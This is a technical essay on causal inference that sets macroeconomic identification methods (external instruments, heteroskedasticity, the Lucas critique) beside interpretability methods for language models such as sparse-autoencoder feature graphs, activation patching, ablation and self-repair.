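Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, tested this on the sixth MLP of Pythia-160M. They trained two SAEs with 32,768 features each on the same 8 billion tokens in the same order. Because the numbering of features is arbitrary, they matched them with the Hungarian algorithm, which pairs each feature in one SAE with a different feature in the other to maximize average similarity. They did this once with encoder directions and once with decoder directions. They counted a feature as shared if both pairings gave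 it the same partner and both cosine similarities were at least 0.7, where 1 means identical directions.

Only 42% of the features were shared. Across nine seeds, about 35% of the features in one dictionary appeared in none of the other eight dictionaries. On Llama 3 8B, with 131,000 features, two seeds shared 30%. Larger dictionaries and more active features per token reduced the overlap, and longer training increased it. SAEs trained with a penalty on absolute values overlapped more than those using TopK, a rule that keeps a fixed number of the largest activations.

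Some of the unmatched features were interpretable. One was active on abbreviated country names in citations of Supreme Court cases, and its description predicted its activity well. Its closest partner in the other dictionary had a similarity of only 0.10 and concerned fragments of foreign words. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE divides the activations in a useful way but does not give a complete list of the features a model uses.

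In a feature graph, arrows reappear less often than features, because an arrow can reappear only if the features at both ends do. If the two features reappear independently, at most 18% of arrows can reappear when 42% of features do, and at most 9% when 30% of features do.

Later work is somewhat more encouraging. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 TopK SAEs on layer 7 of GPT-2, each with 16,384 features. The average feature reappeared in about 75% of the other dictionaries. About 52% of features reappeared in at least 95% of them, and about 10% in at most 5%. They compared only decoder directions and used a different model and a smaller dictionary than Paulo and Belrose did, so the 75% is not directly comparable with Paulo and Belrose's 42%.

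Removing the unstable features also damaged the reconstruction and the model's predictions much less than removing stable ones, even when Gerasimov and colleagues removed four times as many to allow for their lower activity. Many of the unstable features responded to punctuation or fragments of words. Their share levelled off at around 8% after 10 billion tokens, so more training did not eliminate them. An SAE with a penalty on absolute values had almost no unstable features, but it explained 83% of the variance, compared with 89% for TopK.

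An SAE can reconstruct activations accurately before its features stabilize. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared SAEs trained on small samples with one trained on 500 million tokens of activations from Gemma-2-2B. With 5 million tokens, reconstruction was already close to that of the large run, but in one common type of SAE only 2% of features met Paulo and Belrose's criterion for a match. With 50 million tokens, 29% did. Song and colleagues also used 50 million tokens for their graph of Pythia. Their method is different, so the 29% may not apply, but it is a good reason to check whether their features are stable.

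### Missing nodes and arbitrary nodes

An unstable feature could mean that one dictionary missed something the other found, or that both captured the same information but divided it differently. These are different problems for a causal graph, and reconstruction error reveals only the first problem.

Suppose activations vary along two perpendicular directions, p and q, and a feature h in the next layer responds to p with a weight of 1 and does not respond to q. A dictionary with features for p and q gives one arrow to h. A dictionary with features for (p + q)/√2 and (p − q)/√2 reconstructs the activations equally well, but gives two arrows to h, each with a strength of 0.71. Neither graph is missing information. Both predict the same change in h for any given change in the activations, and they differ only in which nodes the effect comes from.

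This is the same rotation problem as in the FAVAR, and Gerasimov and colleagues found evidence of it in SAEs. Individual unstable features rarely reappeared, but the subspaces they spanned were similar from seed to seed. To see whether this could happen with known features, they built artificial data from 80 features pointing in general directions and 20 confined to a single plane. SAEs recovered the 80 almost perfectly with every seed, but those in the plane reappeared only about 25% of the time, since many pairs of directions describe the same plane. Gerasimov and colleagues caution that this need not explain every unstable feature in a real model.

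Ghosh and colleagues prove that dictionaries converge to the same features as their training data grows, but they have to assume that the best dictionary is unique apart from the order of its features. When several dictionaries are equally good, more data does not help choose among them.

Even a perfect replacement score does not determine which nodes a graph should use. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) builds attribution graphs from individual MLP neurons instead of learned features. With all the neurons included, the score is 1.0 because there is no reconstruction error. But neurons are often hard to interpret, and a graph of features could describe the same computation with quite different arrows.

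The type of dictionary can also change the length of a causal chain. On a prompt about capital cities, Ameisen and colleagues found that separate transcoders produced a seven-step path made entirely of Copenhagen features. The CLT collapsed this path into features at layer 1. The shorter graph is easier to read, but it may leave out a real process in which features for Copenhagen and Denmark reinforce each other from layer to layer.

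### Adding the error and retraining the dictionary

Economists often have no data on a variable they suspect is missing, but a language-model researcher can compute the part of an activation that the dictionary missed by subtracting the reconstruction from the original vector. The researcher can then add that difference to the regression as an extra set of variables. If the estimated effect of one feature on another shrinks sharply as a result, it probably depended on something the dictionary missed.

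Whether adding the error to the regression removes the false weight depends on which layer the error comes from. In the recipe example, the layer-8 vector might hold f and a along separate directions while the layer-8 dictionary has a feature only for f. Since f and a tend to rise together, training tilts f's decoder direction towards a. The remaining error is a − 0.5f, which is uncorrelated with f, so adding it to the regression leaves the false weight at exactly 0.5. The layer-7 error contains a, and adding that brings the weight to zero. A researcher should therefore include errors from layers below the supposed cause, at earlier token positions as well as the same one. Even an intervention could mislead, because pushing the activation along f's tilted direction would also raise a.

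Adding the whole error vector creates a different problem. The error and the reconstruction together make up the full activation vector of layer 7, from which the network computes f, so little independent variation in f would remain and its weight could become very erratic. A reasonable compromise, borrowed from the FAVAR, is to add only the error's leading principal components, the few directions in which it varies most. Reporting an arrow's weight with 0, 10 and 50 components would show how much the weight depends on the missing part.

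To test the choice of nodes, the researcher has to retrain the dictionary with several seeds, match the features and refit the graph each time. It helps to remove collapsed features first, as *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) does by dropping any feature whose encoder and decoder directions have a cosine similarity of 0.1 or less. Repeating the test on a network with random weights gives a useful baseline. Gerasimov and colleagues found that few features were stable in a random GPT-2, although automatic descriptions of them could still score well.

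For each arrow, the report should give the number of retrained dictionaries that contain both features and the number of those that also contain the arrow. Suppose an arrow appears in three of ten graphs. If only three dictionaries contain both features, the arrow has appeared every time it could, and the uncertainty is about whether a dictionary will contain both features. If nine contain both, the arrow itself is unreliable, perhaps because it depends on which other features are in the regression.

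When the features at either end keep changing but span a stable subspace, the researcher can treat the subspace as one node and estimate its total effect. The researcher can also build the dictionary from features that recur. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled features from several seeds, kept the most reproducible ones and trained briefly from there, with almost no loss in explained variance.

An arrow that appears after every retraining can still be false if all the dictionaries lack a feature for the same common cause. If none of the ten dictionaries has a recipe feature, all ten graphs may show a false arrow from units of weight to cooking instructions. Every refitted graph, like the original, should therefore include the error components.

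## Outside instruments and interventions on activations

Adding the dictionary's error to a regression helps only if the added components capture the missing cause. Economists who worry about missing causes often look for evidence outside their model, such as an external instrument, which is a variable correlated with one structural shock and no other. Mertens and Ravn (2013) helped popularize the method with a study of tax changes, and many macroeconomists have since used it to study monetary policy. Language-model researchers can go further by patching the model's activations. This solves several of the economists' problems, but a change aimed at one feature can still affect others.

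### Market moves around central-bank announcements

*Monetary Policy Surprises, Credit Costs and Economic Activity* (Gertler and Karadi, 2014) studies how a surprise change in monetary policy affects borrowing costs. A recursive ordering is poorly suited to this question because the central bank and financial markets react to each other within the same month. Gertler and Karadi instead used futures contracts on the federal funds rate, whose prices reflect the rate that traders expect. They measured how far those prices moved in the thirty minutes around each announcement by the Federal Reserve's rate-setting committee. Little other economic news arrives in half an hour, so the move should mostly reflect the announcement.

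Gertler and Karadi tried a recursive ordering and the instrument on the same four monthly series: industrial production, consumer prices, the one-year government bond rate and the excess bond premium. The premium is the part of companies' borrowing costs that neither government rates nor default risk explains. Under the recursive ordering, a surprise tightening seemed to raise production and prices slightly and lower the premium. With the instrument, production fell for about a year and a half, prices barely changed, and the premium rose at once by about a tenth of a percentage point. Their explanation is that a low premium signals a strong economy and the central bank tightens in response, but this response is wrongly counted as a surprise under the recursive ordering.

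Earlier economists had treated such announcement surprises as the policy shock itself. In 2018 Stock and Watson, in *Identification and Estimation of Dynamic Causal Effects in Macroeconomics Using External Instruments*, explained why it is better to treat them as instruments. The half-hour window misses what policymakers reveal in speeches, and any constructed measure contains errors, but an instrument can be partial and noisy as long as it meets two conditions.

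### Relevance and exclusion

Relevance requires the instrument z to be correlated with the target shock. Exclusion, which Stock and Watson call exogeneity, requires z to be uncorrelated with every other shock. If both hold and the target is shock 1, then for each variable i

(covariance of z with u_i) / (covariance of z with u_1) = H_i1 / H_11

where u_i is variable i's forecast error. The strength of the instrument appears in both covariances and cancels, and noise in z that is unrelated to the economy adds nothing to either.

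In the price-puzzle example, the surprise in the interest rate was r = 0.8n + m, with n for inflation news and m for the true policy shock, and next period's inflation was n − 0.5r plus noise. Regressing that inflation on r gave 0.3, although the true effect is −0.5. If z equals m plus unrelated noise, its covariance with r is the variance of m, 0.36, and its covariance with next period's inflation is −0.5 × 0.36 = −0.18. Dividing the second covariance by the first gives the true effect, −0.5, without the economist having to observe the news.

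Stock and Watson distinguish two ways to trace the effect over later periods. An economist can use the instrument to find one column of H, then compute the later effects from the lag matrices. This method requires invertibility. She can instead compute the ratio of covariances separately for each later period, as in the example. This doesn't require invertibility, but z must also be uncorrelated with past and future shocks. If z depends on unknown past shocks, she can add past values of the variables as controls, but this generally requires invertibility.

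Stock and Watson applied both methods to Gertler and Karadi's data. With the period-by-period method, they estimated that industrial production was down about 9.5% two years after a one-point rise in the one-year rate (standard error 7.7 points). With the vector autoregression, they estimated that it was down 2.2% (standard error 1.65 points). With standard errors this large, the gap between the estimates is only weak evidence that the vector autoregression is wrong.

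### Weak instruments and announcements that reveal news

An instrument can satisfy relevance too weakly to be useful. If its covariance with the interest rate is close to zero, the economist divides by a number that is mostly sampling noise, and ordinary confidence intervals become unreliable. A common rule of thumb is that the F statistic should be above 10 when the policy rate is regressed on the instrument. Gertler and Karadi's best instrument reached 17.5 for the one-year bond rate, though it explained only about 8% of that rate's monthly surprises. They would have preferred the two-year rate because it better reflects the Federal Reserve's guidance about future decisions, but none of their instruments reached 10 for it.

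The same announcements can be a weak or a strong instrument depending on the controls. Stock and Watson found an F statistic of 1.7 without controls and 23.7 after adding four months of past values of the instrument and the other variables. The F statistic rises because most of the movement in interest rates comes from earlier months, and the controls remove much of that movement.

*An Identification Strategy for Proxy-SVARs with Weak Proxies* (Angelini, Cavaliere and Fanelli, 2021) suggests finding strong instruments for the other shocks when the shock of interest has only weak ones. In the two-variable example, where variable 1 acts on variable 2, a strong instrument for shock 2 would show that shock 2 does not move variable 1. All of variable 1's forecast error must then come from shock 1, so regressing variable 2's forecast error on variable 1's gives the correct effect of 0.5. This becomes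 harder with more shocks, because each of the other shocks needs an instrument or a further assumption.

Exclusion fails if traders learn something from an announcement besides the bank's policy. They may take a rate rise as evidence that the bank has seen signs of a strong economy. In the example, suppose the announcement also reveals some of the inflation news, so that z = m + 0.3n plus noise. The covariance of z with r becomes 0.36 + 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.6, and its covariance with next period's inflation becomes 0.3 − 0.5 × 0.6 = 0. The economist would conclude that monetary policy has no effect on inflation. With 0.4n instead of 0.3n, the estimate is about +0.09, and the price puzzle reappears.

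Jarociński and Karadi (2020), in *Deconstructing Monetary Policy Surprises*, separate the two kinds of surprise by looking at share prices in the same window. A pure tightening should raise interest rates and lower share prices, whereas good news about the economy should raise both. They find that the two have very different effects and that ignoring the news biases estimates of policy's effects. This is a sign restriction, so it needs the usual check that no mixture of other shocks has the same signs. In *Disentangling Monetary Policy, Central Bank Information, and Fed Response to News Shocks* (2025), they add a third component, which arises when traders misjudge how the Federal Reserve responds to news.

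Bauer and Swanson (2022), in *A Reassessment of Monetary Policy Surprises and High-Frequency Identification*, note that the surprises are correlated with data that were public before the announcement, and attribute this to traders misjudging how the Federal Reserve would respond. After removing the predictable part, they found nearly the same effects on asset prices but substantially larger effects on the wider economy. Contamination by news also biases the estimate towards zero in the example.

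### Pushing one feature and moving another

A researcher who adds feature j's decoder direction to the residual stream has built an instrument for j. Relevance is rarely a problem, because she chooses the size of the push and can check that j's activation rose. She can choose the token positions at random, which makes the push unrelated to anything earlier in the text. Unlike an economist, who observes each quarter only once, she can also run the same text with and without the push, so that the two runs differ only in the push and its effects. She can estimate the total effect of the push itself without assuming invertibility.

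But exclusion still matters. Suppose j truly raises some later quantity by 0.5 per unit, and feature k, at the same layer as j, raises it by 1 per unit. If the two directions overlap so that pushing j by one unit also moves k by 0.3, the later quantity rises by

0.5 + 0.3 × 1 = 0.8

and the researcher overstates j's effect by 60%. If k's effect were −2, she would measure −0.1 and get the sign wrong. Testing more text would only make her more certain of the wrong number.

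If k were in a later layer and rose because the network computes it from j, its rise would be part of j's effect, and 0.8 would be the correct total effect. The rise in k is an error only when it comes from an imprecise intervention.

With a second push, the researcher can separate the two effects. Suppose pushing k by one unit also moves j by 0.2, and the later quantity rises by 1.1. Writing b_j and b_k for the true effects, the two experiments give

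b_j + 0.3 b_k = 0.8

0.2 b_j + b_k = 1.1

and the solution is b_j = 0.5 and b_k = 1. This works only if she has listed every feature that the pushes move, and if effects add up, which a nonlinear network does not guarantee.

The researcher can also choose a direction that raises j's reading without changing k's. In Gemma 2 2B, whose activation vectors have 2,304 entries, a push can raise one linear reading while holding at most 2,303 others fixed. That is too few to cover a dictionary of 16,384 features, but more than enough to cover the few dozen typically active at a token. The researcher would still have to check that the push does not activate features that were inactive.

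Miller, Draye and Schölkopf (2026), in *Superposition Without Interference?*, reduced the overlaps themselves. In a simplified linear model, they proved an upper limit on the output error that a push causes. The part of the limit due to the push grows with the square of the push's size and with the sum of squared overlaps between the pushed feature and all the others. Training can shrink that sum but cannot eliminate it, as with the 3,072 features in Pythia. With 65,536 features in 2,304 dimensions, the sum averages at least 27 across features.

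For their main experiment, they trained a dictionary of that size for Gemma 2 2B with a penalty on overlaps, inserted it halfway through the network, and fine-tuned the language model around it. In 3,960 variations on arithmetic word problems, they replaced the feature for one male first name with the feature for another. The new name appeared in the answer 62.2% of the time without the penalty and 74.9% of the time with the strongest penalty. Arithmetic accuracy was about the same.

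This is good evidence that less overlap makes a swap more reliable, but the evidence about side effects is less clear. Miller and colleagues measured how much a swap changed the set of features the model used afterwards. The change was slightly smaller under the strongest penalty than under none, but larger under the two weaker penalties. The arithmetic is also an easy test because the answer does not depend on anyone's name, as they acknowledge.

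*Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models* changes selected features, then replaces each layer's activations with the dictionary's reconstruction. This replacement also deletes whatever the dictionary failed to reconstruct, so the fair comparison is a run that uses the reconstruction with no features changed. Subtracting only the selected feature's contribution from the original vector avoids the problem.

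### Compensation by later layers

Even a perfectly precise change can have a misleadingly small effect if later parts of the system offset it. Suppose a fall in demand would lower spending by 1, but the central bank cuts the interest rate by 0.7, and each unit of the cut adds 1 to spending. Spending then falls by only 0.3. An economist who compares interest rates with spending will see both fall together and may conclude that each unit cut in the rate reduces spending by 0.43. If the bank offset every shock completely, spending would never change, and interest rates would seem to have no effect on it.

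Suppose removing a component from a language model directly lowers the score of the correct next token by 1. If later layers respond by adding 0.7, the researcher measures a drop of only 0.3. Discarding arrows with measured effects smaller than 0.5 would then delete this one, even though its direct strength is 1.

When part of a network is removed, other parts can compensate, which interpretability researchers call self-repair. Wang and colleagues (2023) removed the attention heads in GPT-2 Small that copy a person's name into the answer and found that backup heads took over part of the job. McGrath and colleagues (2023) removed whole attention layers from a larger model, saw later layers compensate, and named this the Hydra effect. A component can be enough to change the model's behaviour without being necessary for it. Joshi and colleagues cite both studies in warning that an experiment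 on one pathway cannot establish that it is the only one.

Some apparent repair occurs because the model rescales its final vector to a standard size before computing next-token scores. If the removed component supplied a fifth of the vector's squared length and was perpendicular to the rest, the rescaling multiplies what remains by 1/√0.8, an increase of about 12%. If the remaining components also raise the correct token's score, they now raise it by more, although no later layer has taken over the lost function. In 2024 Rushing and Nanda traced part of the self-repair they observed to this rescaling.

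Researchers can measure compensation by running the patched model twice. In one run, they hold the later attention heads and MLPs at their outputs from the unpatched run, which gives the direct effect of −1. In the other, they let those parts respond, which gives the total effect of −0.3. The difference of +0.7 is the compensation. Economists cannot do the same, because they cannot rerun a recession while holding the central bank's policy fixed. A researcher drawing a circuit needs the direct effect, while one who wants to know how deleting the feature would change the model's answers needs the total effect.

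### Ablation checks on groups of features

The 2025 coactivation study is one of the more thorough attempts to test an observational feature graph by intervention. It built a graph for each prompt given to Gemma 2 2B, using dictionaries of 16,384 features per layer:

1. Keep every feature that is among the five most active at any token of the prompt.
2. Draw an arrow between features in adjacent layers if their activations across the prompt's tokens have a correlation above 0.9.
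3. Discard features that are active on more than 1% of tokens in a large body of text.
4. Treat each connected set of the remaining features as one component.

The researchers then looked for components that stand for a concept, such as China, or a relation, such as "capital city". When asked for China's capital, the model gave "Beijing" a probability of 97%. When the researchers set the China component to zero, the top answer became "Madrid", at 39%, followed by other capitals. To steer the model, they zeroed one component and amplified another, so that a question about China might get the answer for Nigeria. The table shows how often the model gave the intended new answer.

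| Component replaced | Country facts | Word translation | Verb forms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept | 96% | 75% | 48% |
| Relation | 93% | 98% | 23% |
| Both | 90% | 64% | 19% |

The results for country facts are impressive, especially since the steering prompts were formatted differently from those used to find the components. But steering towards a verb's synonym, antonym or past tense never worked, although the unmodified model answered all these questions correctly.

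None of this tests the arrows within a group, since any other arrows among the same features would have passed the same tests. The arrows also come from very little data. In a prompt that mentions China once, any two features that are active only at that word have a correlation of exactly 1, whatever each does. The method therefore links them if they are in adjacent layers, and the arrow points upward because of the architecture.

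To test an arrow, a researcher would have to change one feature and measure the other. A good sample would also include pairs of features that the graph leaves unconnected, because testing only the drawn arrows cannot show how many real effects the graph misses.

### Deleting single-token features

Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, tested features one at a time. They chose features tied to a single word or number, because it is clear what deleting such a feature should do. At every position where the feature was active, they subtracted its contribution from the residual stream, ran the rest of the model, and recorded the change in the model's score for the feature's token. For comparison, they deleted other features of similar strength from the same dictionary.

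In 178 of the 208 layers tested in full, across five models, deleting single-token features lowered the token's score significantly more than deleting the comparison features did. Many of the effects were small. About half of the single-token features were for ordinary nouns, and deleting one lowered the noun's score by 0.063 on average, which cuts its odds by about 6% if other tokens' scores stay the same. For numbers and digits, the average fall was 0.522, which cuts the odds by about 41% under the same assumption.

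The effects of deletions also depended on depth. Cho and colleagues compared deletions by depth in four combinations of Gemma model and dictionary. In all four, deletions in the last quarter of the layers lowered the token's score at least three times as much as deletions in the first quarter, but early deletions disrupted the layers above them more. A researcher who looked only at the token's score would therefore underrate early features.

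Cho and colleagues also report how often a token "recovers", meaning that its rank stays within twice what it was before the deletion. For the LlamaScope dictionaries the rate was 96% to 98%. They measured the rank at the same layer as the deletion, by converting the altered vector directly into token scores, so the result excludes any response from later layers. The high rate is evidence of redundancy rather than self-repair, because it shows that the rest of the vector already pointed towards the token. Measuring self-repair would require comparing the direct and total effects at the output.

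They conclude that a feature's causal role depends on the kind of dictionary it comes from. The contrast with LlamaScope supports this only weakly, because the full-depth tests used LlamaScope dictionaries only with Llama-3.1-8B and a DeepSeek model, and the other dictionaries only with Gemma models. A comparison within Gemma 3 1B is better evidence. With one type of dictionary, deletions had significant effects in 9 of 26 layers and the recovery rate was 91%. With another, the figures were 18 of 25 layers and 68%. Since the network was the same, the difference must come from the dictionaries and the features that the method selected from them.

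For feature graphs, this means that even an arrow confirmed by intervention is specific to one dictionary, so a researcher who switches dictionaries should repeat the experiment. However, Cho and colleagues measured the effects of single features on token scores rather than testing a feature graph, so their results do not provide an error rate for arrows between features.

### Whether an effect carries over

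An effect measured accurately on one set of prompts may be different on another. Suppose pushing a feature raises some output by 1 in legal text and has no effect in computer code. The average effect is 0.2 in a sample of 20% legal text and 80% code, and 0.8 with the proportions reversed. A researcher who has measured the effect separately in each kind of text can calculate the average for any mixture of the two, but to calculate it for poetry, which she has not tested, she has to assume that poetry resembles one of them.

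Joshi and colleagues argue that interpretability researchers should state such assumptions openly. They list failures from earlier work, including edits to a model's knowledge that stop working when someone rephrases the question, and steering directions that don't work as intended on unfamiliar inputs. They also examined 186 claims in 50 interpretability papers and judged that about half could be read as stronger than the evidence allowed. The study was a pilot, and its judgements depend on how a reader interprets words like "encodes", but it suggests that overstatement is common.

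They say that what a model would have done under a different intervention is largely unverifiable, which is too pessimistic for claims about a single prompt. A language model's weights are available and its computation is repeatable, so a researcher can rerun the same prompt with the other intervention and observe the result. It remains uncertain whether the intervention changed only the intended concept and whether the result applies to other prompts.

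Retraining is a bigger obstacle, and economists face an equivalent problem. In 1976 Robert Lucas pointed out that people's behaviour depends on the policy they expect, so a relationship estimated under one policy may no longer hold when the policy changes. Suppose firms raise prices by 80% of last year's inflation because the central bank usually lets inflation persist. If the bank starts to bring inflation back to its target within a year, firms will learn to expect this, and the 80% will fall. An economist who kept using the old figure would overestimate how long inflation will last. Similarly, Gertler and Karadi started their sample in July 1979, just before Paul Volcker took over the Federal Reserve, because there was evidence that policy had followed a different pattern before then.

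The Lucas critique does not apply to a single patch, because the network's weights cannot adapt during a run. The patch is like a one-off surprise by a central bank whose usual policy stays the same. The critique does apply if engineers suppress a feature and then continue training. Training rewards the network for finding the lost information elsewhere, so removing the feature may eventually have almost no effect, even if it once had a large one. Miller and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma separately for each penalty, so the improvement in their name swaps shows how a model behaves after adapting to its dictionary, not how well the same dictionary would work in the original Gemma.

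A researcher can test whether a causal arrow survives retraining by measuring the effect of a patch, fine-tuning the model with the source feature suppressed, and then restoring the feature and repeating the patch. The feature's old direction may no longer represent the same thing, so she would need to check what activates it before repeating the patch. If it still represents the same thing but the effect has shrunk, the first measurement was correct for the old weights but no longer describes the network.

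## Linear estimates of a nonlinear system

Most of the methods so far also assume that effects are linear, so that doubling a push doubles its effect and context makes no difference. Economies and transformers are both nonlinear. In *Dynamic Causal Effects in a Nonlinear World*, Kolesár and Plagborg-Møller (2025) worked out what the standard methods estimate when effects are not linear. A regression on an observed shock still works well, but methods that rely on changing variances or non-normal shocks can fail badly.

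### A regression slope as an average of local effects

Suppose a researcher observes a shock x that is independent of everything else that affects the outcome, such as a push of random size on a feature. Let g(x) be the average outcome when the shock equals x. Its slope g′(x) is the marginal effect at x, meaning the effect per unit of a tiny increase from that point. Kolesár and Plagborg-Møller show that the coefficient from a linear regression of the outcome on x converges to

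∫ w(x) g′(x) dx, with w(x) = Cov(1[X ≥ x], X) / Var(X)

where 1[X ≥ x] equals 1 if the shock is at least x and 0 otherwise. The weights w(x) are never negative and add up to 1. They peak at the mean of the shock and fall away on both sides. If every marginal effect is positive, the coefficient is therefore positive too, however curved g is.

For a standard normal shock, w is the normal density, so the coefficient is the average of the marginal effects. The rectifier max(0, x) has a marginal effect of 1 for positive inputs and 0 for negative ones. Each half of the inputs is equally likely, so the coefficient is 0.5. For x², the marginal effect is 2x. Its positive and negative values cancel, so the coefficient is 0 even though the marginal effect is zero only at x = 0.

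| Measure, with a standard normal input | max(0, x) | x² |
|---|---|---|
| Regression coefficient | 0.5 | 0 |
| Marginal effect at x = 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Marginal effect at x = −1 | 0 | −2 |
| Average effect of adding 1 | +0.68 | +1 |
| Average effect of subtracting 1 | −0.32 | +1 |
| Average effect of setting x to 0 | −0.40 | −1 |

A researcher who left out an arrow because its coefficient was 0 would miss everything in the lower half of the last column.

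Economists can miss such effects too. *How Well Are State-Dependent Local Projections Capturing Nonlinearities?* (Zhiheng You, 2026) studies models with squared terms and finds that, when shocks are symmetric, a linear regression gives the same response as a model with no curvature. The paper proposes adding two terms to the regression, the squared shock and an interaction between the shock and the state of the economy. In American data, the expanded regression shows that a monetary tightening reduces real activity much more in a slump than in a boom.

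Kolesár and Plagborg-Møller warn that adding a squared term can give misleading estimates if the true curve is not quadratic. For example, fitting a quadratic to the rectifier gives an estimated marginal effect of 0.5 + 0.4x, which is negative for any x below −1.25, although the rectifier never slopes downwards. The squared term performs well in You's models partly because the true curve there is quadratic. *Causal State-Dependent Local Projections* (2026) adds that nonlinear terms require stronger assumptions about the shock, since the shock's positive part can be predictable even when the shock itself is not.

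### Which inputs carry the weight

The weights depend only on the distribution of the shock X, so a researcher can estimate them without looking at the outcome. Regressing the indicator 1[X ≥ x] on X estimates the weight at each value x, and regressing max(X, 0) on X estimates the total weight on positive shocks.

Kolesár and Plagborg-Møller did this for several published series. Two series of news about American defence spending give much more weight to increases than to cuts, and both contain a huge positive shock in the third quarter of 1950, just after the Korean War began. Estimates based on them therefore mostly describe the effects of sharp military build-ups. Gertler and Karadi's monetary shocks give somewhat more weight to interest-rate cuts than to increases.

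SAE features are far more lopsided. Suppose a feature is off at 99% of tokens, has strength 1 at 0.9% of them and strength 10 at the remaining 0.1%. The step from 0 to 1 then gets 17% of the weight, and the range from 1 to 10 gets 83%, although only one token in a thousand reaches it. Suppose also that a later feature switches from 0 to 1 as soon as this one reaches strength 1, and rises no further. The coefficient is then 0.17, even though turning the first feature on raises the later one by 1.

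For this reason, Kitagawa, Wang and Xu (2025), in *Nonlinearity in Dynamic Causal Effects*, doubt that policymakers can answer their questions with the weighted average. Its weights come from the data and have no direct link to any decision. An engineer deciding whether to delete the feature needs to know the effect of going from on to off, and 0.17 is a poor estimate of that effect.

### Controls that miss a curve

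In a recursive ordering, the shock is the residual from regressing a variable on the earlier ones, which serve as controls. Kolesár and Plagborg-Møller show that the weights are guaranteed to stay positive only if the controls cannot predict this residual, even nonlinearly.

Suppose a control c is standard normal, x = c² + e, where e is independent noise with variance 1, and the outcome is 0.5x − c². A linear regression of x on c has a slope of zero, because c² and c are uncorrelated. The residual therefore contains all of the variation in c², and its variance is 2 + 1 = 3. Its covariance with the outcome is 0.5 × 3 − 2 = −0.5, so the estimated effect is −0.5/3, or about −0.17, when the true effect is 0.5. Adding c² as a control would correct the estimate.

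The condition fails in a transformer, where a feature at layer 9 is an exact function of the layer-8 vectors. If a researcher controls linearly for all these vectors, the residual is the nonlinear part of that function, which a nonlinear formula could predict perfectly. If she controls for only some of them, the residual may also contain hidden common causes. CircuitLasso's linear surrogate has this limitation, as does any other regression on recorded activations. A random push avoids the problem because its size does not depend on the text.

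### Changing variances and the wrong sign

Rigobon's method compares periods in which a shock has different variances. Suppose the shock x is −3 with probability 0.25 and +1 with probability 0.75 in calm periods. In volatile periods, it is −1 with probability 0.8 and +4 with probability 0.2. Its mean is zero in both, and its variance rises from 3 to 4. Suppose the outcome rises by 1 for each unit increase in x when x is negative and by 0.5 when x is positive, so every marginal effect is positive.

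The covariance of x with the outcome is 2.625 in calm periods and 2.4 in volatile ones. The method divides the change in covariance by the change in variance, which gives −0.225/1 = −0.225. The estimate has the wrong sign even though the economist observes x without error. This happens because large negative shocks are more common in calm periods, so the method gives the effects of negative shocks a negative weight.

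Kitagawa and colleagues point out that negative weights do no harm if marginal effects are similar where the weights are negative and where they are positive. This defence is reasonable when theory limits the shape of the curve. But *Dynamic Local Average Treatment Effects in Time Series* (2025) shows that in a general nonlinear model, Rigobon's estimate need not be a weighted average of marginal effects. Kolesár and Plagborg-Møller give the example of an outcome equal to x times a second variable with mean zero. The average effect of x is zero, but Rigobon's method generally estimates a nonzero effect. Many transformers contain multiplications of this kind, so comparing activations on legal text and code could add arrows to an estimated causal graph where the average effect is zero.

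Researchers can test the linear model in this example. If only the variance of x changes, a linear model with an effect of −0.225 implies that the outcome's variance rises by 0.225², or about 0.05. The outcome's variance actually falls by about 0.86, so the economist would notice the mismatch with enough data.

### Non-Gaussian shocks without linearity

Non-Gaussian identification depends even more heavily on linearity. Kolesár and Plagborg-Møller prove that, without linearity, almost any function of the data can count as a shock. If a researcher applies nearly any continuous, reversible transformation to the observed variables and picks one of the transformed variables, some nonlinear model with independent shocks will fit the data exactly and have that variable as one of its shocks. Assuming non-Gaussian shocks doesn't help, because a nonlinear model can turn a shock with one distribution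 into a shock with any other.

A slight curve is enough to mislead the linear methods. In one of their examples, two independent standard normal shocks x and v produce two observed variables:

y_1 = x + v

y_2 = γ(x − v)

where γ is slightly nonlinear. Since rotating normal shocks leaves them independent, y_1 and y_2 are independent too. Because γ bends the second variable a little, only y_1 is normal, and the data seem to meet the method's conditions. Any linear method of this kind will conclude that y_1 is one shock and y_2 is the other. It will attribute 100% of the variance of y_1 to a single shock, when the true figure is 50%.

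No test can reject the linear model, because a linear model in which neither variable affects the other fits these data perfectly. Correlating the squared shocks to check for shared volatility would not reveal the problem either, because those correlations are zero. If γ were exactly linear, both variables would be normal and the method would have no basis for an answer. Because γ is slightly curved, the method gives a wrong answer instead. The same happens in a second example, where both underlying shocks are non-normal and only one effect is curved.

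These examples are contrived, and nobody knows how often activations resemble them. Still, a good fit and independent estimated shocks cannot rule out such errors, whereas patching can in a language model. If a researcher can change the activation that carries x, she will see both y_1 and y_2 move, even though the fitted graph shows no common cause.

### Slopes, gradients and ablations in a transformer

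Researchers often estimate the effect of a patch from a gradient, which is the marginal effect on one prompt at the activation's current value. A full ablation sets the activation to zero. Dividing the resulting change in the output by the change in the activation gives the marginal effect averaged evenly over the values between the starting value and zero. A population coefficient is a weighted average of marginal effects over the inputs in the sample, so it also averages over contexts, while the other two measures hold the rest of the prompt fixed. In a linear system, all three are equal.

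Attention shows how far apart they can be. Suppose a position divides its attention between two earlier tokens, and the share going to the first is 1/(1 + e^(−s)), where s is the first token's score minus the second's. Across prompts, s is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 2. On one prompt, s is 4 and the share is 0.98.

| Measure | Effect on the share, per unit of s |
|---|---|
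| Population coefficient | 0.15 |
| Gradient at s = 4 | 0.018 |
| Ablation from s = 4 to 0 | 0.12 |

The gradient is small because attention is nearly saturated, so a small change in the score barely changes the attention share. But removing the whole score difference would cut the share from 0.98 to 0.5. *AtP* (2024) finds many false negatives of this kind among the keys and queries from which attention computes its scores. It proposes recomputing the attention shares exactly and using the gradient only for the rest of the network.

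Averaging gradients along the path from one value to the other also works. In a worked example from *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), the output rises by 0.993 as the input goes from 0 to 1, but the gradient at 1 is only 0.034. The average of five gradients evenly spaced along the path is about 0.95.

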